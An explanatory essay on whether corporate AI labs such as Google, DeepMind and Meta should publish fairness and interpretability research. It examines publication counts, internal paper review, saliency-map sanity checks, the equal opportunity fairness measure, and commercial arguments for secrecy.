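# Should corporate AI labs publish their fairness and interpretability research?

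## What corporate labs publish, and what "over 1,000 papers" counts

A corporate AI lab is an AI research group that a company owns and funds. Some labs, such as Google Research and Google DeepMind, are part of firms that earn most of their money from other businesses. Others, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are companies whose main products are AI models. The labs build many of the AI systems that the public uses, and some of their staff study whether those systems treat groups of people unequally and what happens inside them when they produce an output. Because the company employs these researchers, it controls which of their findings outsiders can read.

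That control became a public controversy in December 2020, when Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, left the company after a conflict over a paper on the risks of large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to process and produce language). Google said she had resigned, but she said Google had fired her. People take roughly four positions on the wider question: labs should publish openly, they may keep results that give them a commercial advantage, they should hold back results that could help someone do harm, or someone outside the company should decide.

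During the same weeks, Google pointed to the more than 200 papers on responsible AI it had published in a year, out of a total of over 1,000. "Responsible AI" is the companies' umbrella term for work on fairness, interpretability, privacy, safety and social effects. It is hard to determine what these two numbers count, so they are not a straightforward measure of openness.

### Why a company pays for papers

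On an older page about its publications, Google said that publishing lets it share ideas with, and learn from, the wider scientific community. It added that its papers are often stronger because the ideas have been tested in real products before publication.

Companies also have a commercial reason to pay for research with no product in view. *Why did Google Brain exist?*, an essay about Google's former deep-learning research team, lists what the company got from work that began as pure research. The list includes TensorFlow (software for building neural networks), the specialised chips called TPUs, a much better Google Translate, and the Transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots. The essay credits a culture in which researchers rather than managers chose the topics. It lists only successes, so it doesn't show what the average project returned. It is also an argument for doing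 open-ended research, which a company could in principle do without publishing the results. Hiring is part of what connects doing research to publishing it, because researchers build their careers on publications and many would hesitate to take a job where they couldn't publish.

Google did not run its research like a university department, though. In 2012 a reader commented on Welsh's *Google's hybrid approach to research* (2012), a blog post by a Google engineer, and asked whether even the company's research scientists avoided work done just to publish papers. The reply was that, with possible exceptions, such research was "somewhat unusual" at Google. Most papers came out of work that the company wanted for other reasons.

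### Fairness research and interpretability research

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and 100 applicants in each of two groups would repay. The model wrongly rejects 10 of them in the first group and 30 in the second, so it makes this mistake three times as often for the second group. Nobody designed it to treat the groups differently, and its overall accuracy may look fine.

Fairness research measures such gaps and looks for ways to shrink them. Much of the work is deciding which gap matters. One standard, equal opportunity, requires the model to approve the same share of *qualified* applicants in each group. Another, demographic parity, requires it to approve the same share of *all* applicants in each group. If a larger share of one group would repay, a perfect model, which approves exactly the people who would repay, meets equal opportunity but fails demographic parity.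 An author who calls a model fair therefore has to specify the measure.

Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, gave some examples in his annual review, *Looking Back at 2020, and Forward to 2021* (Dean, 2021). They include methods for measuring gendered associations in language models and for reducing gender bias in Google Translate. (A translation system may choose "he" or "she" by stereotype when the original sentence leaves a person's gender open but the other language requires a choice.) He also mentions a study of what fairness should mean in India, where the data, infrastructure and social setting differ from those most fairness researchers had in mind.

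Interpretability research tries to explain an AI system's outputs, or its internal computation, in terms that people can understand. For example, to find out why a photo app labels a picture "rabbit", a researcher can cover one small patch of the picture at a time, run the model again, and record how far its confidence in "rabbit" drops. The researcher then maps the results over the photo, with the brightest colour on the patches that caused the largest drops. If the brightest patches are on the ears, the model is probably using the right evidence, but if they are on the lawn, it has learned to associate rabbits with grass. The same procedure works on text, where a researcher can delete a word from a loan application and see how the decision changes.

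Some methods work with whole concepts instead of pixels. Dean describes one, TCAV, with which Google's researchers could show that "fur" and "long ears" were important to a rabbit prediction. In 2020 they extended it to find a set of concepts *sufficient* to explain the prediction. Sufficiency is a much stronger claim than importance, since an important concept may be one of fifty. Another approach, the concept bottleneck model, builds the explanation into the system. Researchers train one layer of the network to match concepts that experts defined in advance, such as "bone spurs present" for an X-ray, and the model makes its final prediction from that layer. A user can then switch a concept on or off and see how the prediction changes.

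### From draft to publication

Google's rules for publishing papers are unusually well known because the dispute with Gebru exposed them. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed both her message to colleagues and the email Dean sent to staff afterwards. Dean later put his email online himself (MIT Technology Review, 2020).

Researchers first circulate a draft of a paper among colleagues. Gebru wrote that she had sent hers to more than 30 researchers for comment, and had told the public-relations and policy staff about the idea before she started writing. The authors then submit the draft to the company's publication review. According to Dean's email, every paper that goes outside the company needs this review, and Google requires two weeks for it. Reviewers often ask for changes and sometimes find a paper unsuitable for submission.

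Eight current and former employees told Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin that Google's standard review checks for pitfalls such as the disclosure of trade secrets. In 2020 Google added a further round of review, by lawyers, policy staff and public-relations staff, for subjects it considered sensitive. Dean's email shows that reviewers can also assess a paper's scholarship. He wrote that Gebru's paper discussed the environmental impact of large models without considering later research on efficiency, and raised concerns about bias without considering recent work on reducing it. Academic referees might make the same objections, but they don't work for the company that builds the models.

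People disagree about how strictly Google applied the two-week rule. Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits* reported that Gebru submitted her paper for internal review on October 7 and that it was approved a day later. By Dean's account, the authors then sent it to the conference, and a team from several departments later reviewed and rejected it, so the first approval was evidently not final. A staff group, Google Walkout for Real Change, used data from internal reviews to dispute what Dean had said about the rule.

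Once the company approves a paper, it can be published in several places, which differ in who checks it. The prestigious route in AI is a conference, where other scientists review submissions unpaid and recommend acceptance or rejection. Conferences depend on these volunteers, and VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020) reported that some had begun refusing to review Google's work until the company changed its stance on Gebru. The threat had some weight because one analysis found that Google was the world's largest contributor to AI research conferences. Authors can also post a preprint, a version that hasn't been peer reviewed, usually on the server arXiv. Or the company can put an article on its own website without outside review.

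Much of what labs release isn't a paper. Google used its publications page to encourage staff to spread their ideas through industry forums, standards bodies, open-source software and even product features. Marian Croak, a Google vice-president, writes in Dean and Croak's 2021 company article, *A decade in deep learning, and what's next*, that the fairness teams came to think they could have more effect by also teaching engineers. They launched a course in 2018 and that year also began building a series of tools that let developers test their data and models for bias. A count of papers includes none of this work, although an engineer with a biased model may find such a tool more useful than a paper.

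### Where the 1,000 and the 200 come from

The best-known version of Google's figure is in a Reuters story from December 2020. Dave and Dastin reported that, according to Dean, Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on developing AI responsibly in the last year, "among more than 1,000 projects in total". The reporters paraphrase Dean and don't say where he gave the numbers. Neither number is in the text of his email to staff that Platformer printed.

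The word "projects" matters because one project can lead to three papers, a piece of software, or nothing that outsiders ever see. When Dean wrote under his own name, he counted papers and gave smaller totals. In January 2021 he put Google Research's output for 2020 at more than 800 publications. Later that year, in the article with Croak, he wrote that "we publish nearly 1000 papers a year", of which around 200 related to responsible AI. The phrase "over 1,000 papers" therefore combines Reuters's number with Dean's noun, and neither source supports the combination.

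The counts may differ for innocent reasons. The 800 may cover only Google Research and the 1,000 the whole company, or some papers from late 2020 may not have reached the list by early January. But the difference affects the share, which people tend to remember. Two hundred papers are a fifth of 1,000 and a quarter of 800.

The figure of 200 is more consistent. A Google spokesman repeated it in BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, citing "200+ publications in the last year alone" and hundreds of people working on responsible AI. That makes three statements with roughly the same number, but all three come from Google, and none of them identifies which papers are included.

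### More than 300 papers in twelve years

In *End-to-end responsibility*, a May 2024 report on how it manages AI risks, Google gave a different count of its responsible AI papers, more than 300 since 2012.

This is very hard to reconcile with the earlier figure. If Google published 200 such papers in the year to December 2020, only about 100 remain for all the other years since 2012 together. The discrepancy is worse if 200 was a yearly rate, as Dean stated in 2021, because two years at that rate come to 400. Spread evenly, 300 papers over twelve years is 25 a year, an eighth of what Dean claimed. "More than 300" could literally mean 700, but a company advertising its record has no reason to understate it like that. The newer count also includes the archive of Google DeepMind, which in 2020 was a separate lab under the same parent company, so if anything it should be higher.

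The most likely explanation is that the two counts use different categories. Dean used a broad one in his review of 2020. Under the heading "Responsible AI", he included work on fairness and interpretability, but also studies of how an attacker can extract private training data from a language model, how someone with ordinary paid access can build a close copy of another company's model, and how thirteen published defences against manipulated inputs fail. Many people would classify those studies as computer security. Google doesn't explain its method for the 2024 count, but it linked to its publications site with a filter for one category, "responsible AI", which suggests that the number follows the site's labels. If so, a security paper labelled as security would be left out.

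The narrower category is loosely defined too. Nine months later, Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) still gives the total as "more than 300" and lists a selection of 19 recent publications on the subject. Judging by the titles, two are clearly interpretability work on sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to name. Another offers tools for finding health-equity harms in language models, which is clearly fairness research. The selection also includes the technical report on Imagen 3, Google's image generator, an essay on the promise of AI for science, and a post from the company's security blog. Readers can't tell from either the 200 or the 300 figure how much Google publishes on fairness and interpretability, because neither separates those subjects from the rest.

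It is unclear whether Google has given a yearly number since 2021. Its *Progress Report* (2026) presents research from 2025 through examples, including a paper on security principles for AI agents and another on what might happen when many agents trade with one another.

In 2026, Google Research's *Publications* site listed a running total of 11,943 items, on every subject from quantum chemistry to computer chip design. Among the newest entries, one is marked "Sent for review" and another is still under review at a journal, so neither has passed peer review. A third is a short thought experiment about programmers' productivity. A fourth tests how language models judge 2,484 real pairs of job candidates and vacancies, and is presented as a basis for research on interpretability and consistency in automated hiring. Whoever sorts the entries could count it as fairness research, interpretability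 research, or an ordinary benchmark, and a yearly total depends on a few hundred such decisions.

Even with perfect categories, a count gives every paper the same weight. The 2019 paper that proposed model cards counts the same as the thought experiment about programmers. Model cards are short documents describing what a model is for and how it performs for different groups. OpenAI adopted them for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Google was still publishing them in 2025.

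The total also doesn't reflect how frank the papers are. A paper counts once whether or not its authors softened a finding at a manager's request. Dave and Dastin reported at least three such requests at Google in 2020.

The largest gap is the papers that never left the company. Dean wrote in his email that Google had approved dozens of papers by Gebru and her Google co-authors. He acknowledged that reviewers find some papers unsuitable, but he didn't say how many. Unless readers know how many drafts went into review, they can't tell whether 200 papers was nearly everything the researchers wrote on responsible AI that year or, for example, half of it. Even that number would leave out studies that researchers never began because they expected a refusal.

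## The case for publishing openly

People who want AI labs to publish openly can point to Google's own promises. In 2018 Google adopted seven AI Principles, which it called "concrete standards" that would govern its research and affect its business decisions. In the sixth, on scientific excellence, it promised to "responsibly share AI knowledge" by publishing research, best practices and teaching materials to "enable more people to develop useful AI applications".

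This promise was in force in 2020, when Google and Gebru fell out over her paper, but it has limits. The word "responsibly" leaves the company room to withhold research. The promise also covers research that helps people build applications, which is only part of what a fairness team writes, so it doesn't clearly cover a paper on the risks of large language models.

Google published a good deal under its 2018 AI principles. Its 2019 update, *Responsible AI*, reported more than 75 papers and 12 new open-source tools in a year. Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) gave a figure of 200, but it counted "research papers and articles" together, so at least in that version not all of the 200 were papers.

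In February 2025 Google replaced its seven principles with three. The new text, *AI Principles*, still mentions "open inquiry" and still commits the company, under safety and security research, to "sharing our learnings with the ecosystem". The sentence about publishing research is gone. A company can share learnings in a blog post or at a closed industry meeting. Google's practice may not have changed much, since it promised again in its 2026 progress report to "share research and tools with the broader ecosystem". But a researcher whose paper is held up in review can no longer cite a principle that mentions publishing research.

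The principles contain only one argument for openness, that other developers benefit. Advocates also argue that outsiders can find errors in published work, that regulators and the public need evidence from the people who have access to the systems, and that good researchers will want to work where they can publish.

### Outsiders can find errors

The history of saliency maps is a good test of the argument about errors. A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that mattered to a model's prediction. Researchers can make one by covering a photo of a rabbit patch by patch and recording how the model's score for "rabbit" changes, but this is slow. Many faster methods use the gradient, which measures how much that score would change if each pixel changed slightly. By 2018 researchers had proposed many variants and often judged them by eye. A crisp outline of a bird seems to show that the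 model has recognised the bird.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depended on the model at all. They replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, an image classifier that anyone could download, with random numbers. They worked in 17 steps, starting with the layers nearest the output, and redrew the maps after each one. By the end none of the learned weights remained, so a map that explained the network's predictions should have changed completely.

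The plain gradient and GradCAM maps changed. But Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, gave almost the same picture throughout. So did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps together.

In a second test, the researchers trained a model on images with shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a model trained on the correct labels. The model trained on shuffled labels could only memorise wrong answers, and it did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the prediction. Adebayo and colleagues compare the test to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If the explanation of a diagnosis stays the same afterwards, it did not depend on the link between scan and diagnosis.

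They also suggested that the failed methods may have been acting like edge detectors, simple programs that mark sharp changes of brightness in an image. An edge detector uses no model or training data, yet its output looked strikingly similar to the maps from Guided Backpropagation.

Some methods gave a mixed result. They fooled people because they multiply the gradient by the pixel's own value, or do something close to that. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the black pixels have the value 0, so their product is 0 whatever the gradient is, and the digit stays visible even if the gradient is random. Randomising the top layers was almost enough to scramble which pixels counted for the prediction and which against, but someone looking only at the bright shape wouldn't notice.

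This correction depended on the explanation methods being public, because the test runs each method on a working model and then on a ruined one. Adebayo and colleagues used open-source versions of the methods released by PAIR, a Google team. If every method had been a trade secret, each owner could have tested its own, but nobody could have compared them.

The test had to be public too, because many people who relied on the failed methods didn't work at Google and wouldn't have seen an internal memo. One group, for example, had already built Guided Backpropagation into a system for detecting shadows in ultrasound scans.

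The people who found this error were mostly insiders. Five of the six authors gave Google addresses, and the sixth, Adebayo, was at MIT but did the work during a residency at Google. Been Kim, one of the five, had helped invent one of the methods being tested. The case therefore shows that a company's own researchers can be good critics of their field, at least when the company lets them publish, but it is weaker evidence that outsiders catch what insiders miss.

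The follow-up work is better evidence for publishing, because other researchers could check the test itself. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reported that the result of the weight test depends on the task the model has learned. The researchers built tasks in which they knew what a good map should show. Each image contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and only one determined the label. They trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape, then checked whether the map highlighted the right object. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this modified check, so Guided Backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, may be more useful than it seemed then.

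Even so, the original test still has value, and researchers continue to use it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied it to models that locate objects in a picture. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran it on the maps from its own new image model and reported that randomising the weights changed the maps a lot. Anyone who relies on the test can also read about its weakness, which would be much harder if Google had kept the test as an internal quality check.

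### Other developers can adopt the safeguards

Inventing a safeguard can take a team of specialists several years, while using one may take an engineer a few days. This is the main reason to think publication helps small developers more than large ones, which could often pay to repeat the work.

*Google Research, 2022 & beyond* (Croak, 2023) describes a typical case, in which a program that rates comments for toxicity may give different scores to "I am a man" and "I am a lesbian", although neither sentence is abusive. Google released a software library, Counterfactual Logit Pairing, that helps developers train a model to react less to such changes in identity terms. A small company that runs a discussion forum could use the library even if none of its employees could have developed it.

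Other releases save people the work of building their own measures. Google and the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk published a scale of ten skin tones, which developers can use to check whether a camera or an image search works equally well for darker skin. Google also released a list of 590 words and phrases for testing whether text generators repeat stereotypes. More recently, it has given away SynthID, which puts an invisible watermark in AI-generated content, and a set of models that detect hate speech and harassment.

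Google also gains when others follow its practices. Google's *A shared agenda for responsible AI progress* described nearly 200 of the company's papers as work "to support and develop industry norms". A company that writes the norms will probably write ones its own products can meet. Small developers can still benefit from a free tool, but they should check what it measures before treating a good score as proof of anything.

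How much outside researchers can do also depends on which system the company opens up. Gemma Scope, a set of interpretability tools that Google released in 2024, lets them study the inner workings of Gemma 2, a small model that anyone can download. They can't use it to study Gemini, the larger model family in Google's own products. Some of what they learn from Gemma may also hold for Gemini, but they can't confirm that without Google's help.

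### Regulators and the public get evidence

A company's staff can study its AI systems in ways that nobody else can. If they don't publish, the argument goes, lawmakers have to decide on rules based on little more than marketing and leaks. This argument is weaker when the public wants to know something that outsiders can check without seeing the model.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed the equal opportunity standard, which outsiders can check in this way. (Moritz Hardt, then at Google, later also worked on the saliency study.) Suppose that a lender has 100 applicants in each of two groups who would repay a loan. It approves 80 of them in group A and 60 in group B. Equal opportunity requires the two approval rates to match:

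P(approved | would repay, group A) = P(approved | would repay, group B)

Here the left side is 0.8 and the right side is 0.6, so the lender fails by 20 percentage points. Among people who would have repaid, the lender turns away 40 in 100 in group B, twice the 20 in 100 it turns away in the other group.

The lender can close the gap without rebuilding its model. For example, it might approve everyone with a credit score above 620, while another 20 of every 100 good borrowers in group B score between 590 and 620. If it lowers the cut-off for group B to 590, it approves 80 out of 100 good borrowers in both groups. It could also raise the cut-off for group A and lower the one for group B until it approves, say, 70 out of 100 in each. Hardt and colleagues show how to find the pair of cut-offs that costs the lender least.

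This usually costs the lender money. Suppose that 10 people who will default also score between 590 and 620 in group B. In the paper's main example, a loan to someone who defaults costs the lender about 4.6 times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid. Approving the 20 good borrowers gains 20 units and approving the 10 bad ones loses about 46, so the lender is about 26 units worse off. Hardt and colleagues consider it a virtue of the measure that the lender now loses money when it can't tell good borrowers from bad ones in group B, and can reduce that loss by collecting better data. Under a single cut-off, the harm falls instead on the good borrowers who are refused.

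An outsider can do this calculation without knowing how the model works. They need to know which group each applicant belongs to, whether the lender approved them, and whether they repaid. Hardt and colleagues demonstrated this on FICO scores, which many American lenders use and whose formula is secret. They took data on 301,536 people from a Federal Reserve report to Congress. With one cut-off for everybody, black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not. The researchers also estimated that a lender would keep 92.8% of the maximum profit under equal opportunity, compared with 99.3% under a single cut-off and 69.8% under demographic parity.

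For this kind of question, the public needs only the method and the outcomes, so the company's researchers don't have to publish a study of their model. But outcomes can be hard to get. A lender, for example, never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The FICO data largely avoid this problem because they record whether a person fell behind on any account, including accounts with other lenders. For most AI products, no central bank collects such records, and the company holds whatever data exist.

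Outcome data also don't show why a gap exists. One lender might adjust its scores by the language an applicant speaks at home, which in practice reveals ethnicity. Another might look only at income, which predicts repayment but is lower on average in one group. Most people would judge the two lenders differently, but Hardt and colleagues constructed a similar pair of cases in which the scores, groups and repayments follow exactly the same pattern, so no test that uses only those data can tell them apart. They conclude that their measure can't prove a decision fair or unfair, and that someone has to investigate what goes into the decision. The company is in the best position to do that, and research by its own staff adds most here.

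Outsiders depend on the company even more for answers about a model's internal computation. The gradient methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested require access to the weights. If a company runs a model only on its own servers, only its employees and the people it lets in can use these methods. Google's *Responsible Development of AI* presents published research and open-source tools as ways the company advances interpretability and accountability, but the tools alone don't let outsiders examine the internal computation of its closed models.

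### Researchers who want to publish will join and stay

The fourth argument is that publishing is in the company's own interest. Since researchers' careers depend on publications, a lab that lets them publish should find it easier to recruit and keep them. During Adebayo's residency, for example, Google had a talented researcher working on its problems, and he could publish the results under his own name.

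There is less evidence that publishing openly helps labs recruit and keep researchers than there is for the other arguments. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* reports that after "a prominent researcher left", the company changed its research review process to make it more consistent and transparent. It had also more than doubled the team that works on retaining staff. This suggests that managers saw a connection between how Google reviews papers and whether people want to work there. But Google described the larger retention team as part of its commitments on racial equity, and the concerns it mentioned included relationships with managers and peers. The update gives no figures for people who left or turned down jobs because of limits on publication.

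The argument that open publishing helps a lab keep its researchers also depends on what rival employers offer. A researcher who can publish freely at another lab has a reason to leave, but if every lab becomes more secretive at the same time, the only alternative may be a university with far less computing power. This argument could therefore weaken as labs become more secretive, which is when the other arguments for publishing matter most.

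### Publishing methods without product results

A critic can accept most of this and still object that publishing a method is different from publishing how one's own product performs. The objection applies to both worked examples. Hardt and colleagues tested another company's credit scores, and Adebayo and colleagues used standard research datasets. Neither paper shows whether Google's advertising system or photo search treats people fairly.

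When Google does describe its products, it often leaves out what a reader would need to check the claim. Croak wrote that earlier fairness research had helped to reduce "unexpected shocking Search results by 30%", especially for searches related to ethnicity, sexual orientation and gender. She did not say how common such results had been, so the reduction could be from 10 in every 100 searches to 7, or from 10 in every million to 7. She also did not explain who decided what counted as shocking.

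Google's 2025 progress report has a similar gap. The company tested its Gemma models for bias on two public benchmarks, WinoBias and BBQ, and wrote that the results were "within acceptable thresholds" for its internal policies. The report gives neither the scores nor the thresholds, though it refers readers to the model cards for the evaluations. Google's researchers originally designed model cards to break performance down by group, but the company acknowledges that its recent cards contain only "some of the same categories".

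Published methods let regulators ask for the right results. Before 2016, a regulator could ask a lender whether its model was fair, and the lender could answer yes without giving figures. A regulator who has read "Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" (Hardt et al., 2016) can ask for each group's approval rate among people who repaid. Published methods also help people who have their own data, as the FICO study shows.

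This reply supports the first two arguments well, since people can correct and reuse a method whatever the company discloses about its products. It supports the argument about evidence much less, because the public can't learn how a particular system treats people unless somebody publishes results for that system. Google has shown that it can publish such results when it chooses to. With Gemini 3, it published a report on how it had tested the model for severe risks, such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and why it had judged the model safe to release. A comparable report on fairness would give error rates for each group, along with the test data or enough detail for someone else to repeat the measurement.

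## The case for keeping research secret for commercial reasons

When a company publishes a result, its competitors can read it for free, though the company may have spent years of salaries and computing time on it and on ideas that failed. Defenders of commercial secrecy doubt that a company can keep publishing in a competitive market. If customers move to a rival that copied its work, the company loses the income that pays for research, including research on fairness and safety.

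The argument fits OpenAI and Anthropic better than Google, even though Google is the usual example of a company that gave away too much. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling AI models, while Google could pay for a lab out of its advertising business.

### The transformer paper

In 2017 eight researchers working at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. Most earlier language systems read a sentence one word at a time, which made training slow. A transformer compares all the words with each other at once. For each word it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. In "The dog dropped the ball because it was tired", the network matches the query of "it" against the key of every word. The better the match, the more of that word's value it mixes into its new representation of "it", so a well-trained network would probably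 take a lot from "dog". The whole operation fits on one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, d is the length of each key, and softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. A competent engineer could program this from the paper, and OpenAI's engineers did. The T in "GPT" stands for "transformer", and Márquez calls Google's design a fundamental component of OpenAI's models in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

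In *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, a Chinese news article on how rarely AI start-ups publish, 许 (2026) cites Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, who pointed out that a drug company can publish a finding and still protect it with a patent, while an AI company often gains very little from disclosing a technical advance. In the same article, Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, called the transformer paper a cautionary tale. Google patented some aspects of the technology, but nobody paid Google for it.

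Patents work much less well for AI methods than for drugs. One likely reason is that a chemist can buy a rival's pill and analyse it, whereas an AI company runs its methods on its own servers, where a patent holder can't inspect them. Engineers can also often get around a patent by changing a detail of the method while keeping most of the benefit.

The transformer is a less clear-cut case for secrecy than people make it sound. Secrecy would have given Google more time, but the company already had the transformer five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT and, as Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* notes, was late to capitalise on it. Google had also benefited from other people's published research, since the idea of attention came from earlier work on translation, much of it done at a university.

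### Why companies let researchers publish, and when they stop

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern studied job offers to biologists who had finished their doctorates. He compared the different offers each person had received, because the best researchers can get both high pay and the freedom to publish, which would distort a comparison between people. Offers that gave a scientist more freedom to choose and publish research tended to come with lower pay, so employers in effect saved money by allowing publication. Stern also considered a second motive for employers, that a company may hear of other people's discoveries earlier if its scientists take part in open science.

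In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) checked whose patents cited about 800,000 papers that companies published between 1980 and 2015. Companies produced more research when their own inventions drew on it and less when their rivals' inventions did. This supports the claim that copying discourages research. But they measured research by counting publications, so a company that kept doing research but stopped publishing would look much like one that had closed its lab.

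A hypothetical example shows how the two findings fit together. Suppose a lab employs 200 researchers at $500,000 a year each, and each would want 10% more if they could never publish. Letting them publish saves the lab $10 million a year. One of their papers describes a cheaper way to train models, and the lab expects to lose $50 million in sales once rivals copy it. The lab should withhold that paper and publish the others, because withholding the others would annoy the researchers without protecting any sales. The economics therefore favour a narrow secrecy rule that judges each paper by what a rival could do with it.

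### DeepMind's embargo

Google DeepMind's 2025 rules on publishing research look narrow at first. The Financial Times reported on them that April, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers now needed several approvals before they could publish, and some papers had to wait six months, according to a summary of the story in *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, describes the embargoed papers as strategically sensitive work on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind refused some papers altogether.

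DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and had updated its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to wider research. *Shifting Tides*, a joshuaberkowitz.us blog post about the story, reports that DeepMind also said it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. This doesn't contradict the scientists, because a lab can publish hundreds of papers and still withhold the few that its competitors most want to read. Márquez reports that one DeepMind researcher doubted the company would release the transformer paper today.

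Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, feared that the rules would affect more kinds of research. She told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing projects as important as AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, so readily again. An embargo on generative AI papers probably wouldn't cover most such work. But Google's parent company also owns a drug-discovery business, so protein research could become "strategic" too.

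The value of a six-month embargo depends on how long the secret would last anyway. If rivals would learn of a technique in eight months, the embargo preserves most of the lead and only delays the researcher's publication. If they would learn of it in two, the last four months of the embargo protect nothing. People who work at leading labs told the journalist Reed Albergotti that secrecy makes little difference, because staff change employers so quickly that the research might as well be public. In June 2026, for instance, Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper and was by then co-leading Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI.

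By contrast, Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, thought that the retreat from open research was one of the things slowing AI down (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). He called it "a shame" but "understandable" that commercial pressure kept companies from sharing some work as openly as before. He didn't estimate how much this slowed progress. If he is right, secrecy keeps a company's ideas from its rivals, but the company also loses the ideas that its rivals now keep from it.

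The rules may also have led staff to leave DeepMind. "If you're not allowed to publish, that's a career killer", one scientist told the Financial Times, and ITdaily reports that some people left directly because of the restrictions. Nolan cites figures from Zeki Data, which tracks where technical staff work. In the second quarter of 2023, about 12 researchers or advanced engineers joined DeepMind for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 only about 2 did. Zeki's founder said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules.

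Much else happened in those three years. The current and former DeepMind staff whom Nolan interviewed blamed the departures on large cash offers from rivals, low morale, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in companies that were about to go public. Many of those who left in the last year also went to companies that are hardly more open. Meta, which had tightened its own review of papers by then, took 21% of them, and OpenAI took 14%. 许 describes a study of 317 AI start-ups by John Ioannidis's team at Stanford, which counted papers with a company researcher as first or corresponding author. Only 8 of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had five or more. The study understates what OpenAI makes public because it leaves out blog posts and technical reports, which many AI companies prefer to journals. Still, if the right to publish papers mattered as much to AI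 researchers as it did to Stern's biologists, we would expect fewer of them to have moved to these companies. Perhaps the pay is now high enough to outweigh it.

It is also hard to tell whether the embargo helped Google commercially. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company had lost ground to OpenAI and Anthropic and that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines. Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on a failure to prioritise coding abilities, which no publication rule would have fixed. Google might have fallen further behind without the embargo, but nobody has shown that it would have.

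### Meta's FAIR lab

FAIR, the research lab that Yann LeCun co-founded at Meta (then Facebook) in 2013, had a reputation for openness. Its researchers developed Meta's first Llama language models and PyTorch, free software that much of the field uses to build neural networks.

In autumn 2025 The Information reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that work from Meta's FAIR lab would have to pass an additional review before publication. Six people said some members of the lab saw the change as a restriction on their freedom. Meta's commercial reason was much the same as DeepMind's. It had pushed FAIR to contribute more to its products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors.

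Meta disputed The Information's report. heise's *FAIR* quotes a spokesperson who said "we have not prevented researchers from publishing". Both accounts can be true, since a review can delay or change papers without stopping any. The report describes a new review step and doesn't identify a paper that failed it.

That September, LeCun was upset enough to tell colleagues that perhaps he should resign as FAIR's chief scientist, according to two of The Information's sources. By November he was planning to leave Meta. *LLM-pilled*, French Tech Journal's report on a talk he gave later, lists discussion of restricting publications among his reasons. That discussion came after Meta had drawn FAIR into its language-model teams' short-term goals, so the review was probably one grievance among several.

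Events at DeepMind and Meta cast doubt on the claim that secrecy protects the budget for safety research. ITdaily reports that DeepMind gave more resources to the teams building Gemini products than to those doing research. According to Fortune (2025), former Meta employees said that FAIR was "dying a slow death" while the company favoured commercial teams, and Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025. Neither source reports separately on fairness or safety staff, who may have fared better or worse than the rest. Still, a company can spend the money it gains by protecting its market on its next product instead of on fairness or safety research, and competition gives it a reason to.

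### What a rival could use

A fairness audit is less useful to competitors than a cheaper way to train a model, which any of them could use to save money. Suppose a company finds that its speech recognition makes twice as many mistakes with one regional accent as with another. A competitor could mention this in an advertisement, and might think to test its own product for the same fault, but it couldn't use the error rates to build anything. The company can also report them without revealing its model's design or training data.

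A company can even have a commercial reason to tell rivals about fairness methods. In the credit-score example of Hardt and colleagues, switching from a single cut-off to equal opportunity costs a lender 6.5% of the maximum profit. A lender that switches alone gives up money that its competitors keep, so it is better off if they adopt the rule too, which they can do only if they know about it.

Some fairness research improves products. If engineers find that a particular mix of training recordings halves a speech recognizer's mistakes on an accent it had handled poorly, a competitor could use that mix to win customers with that accent. The company could publish the gap in error rates between accents before and after the change, and keep the mix secret for a while. Small developers would be worse off without the method, but the public would still learn how well the product works.

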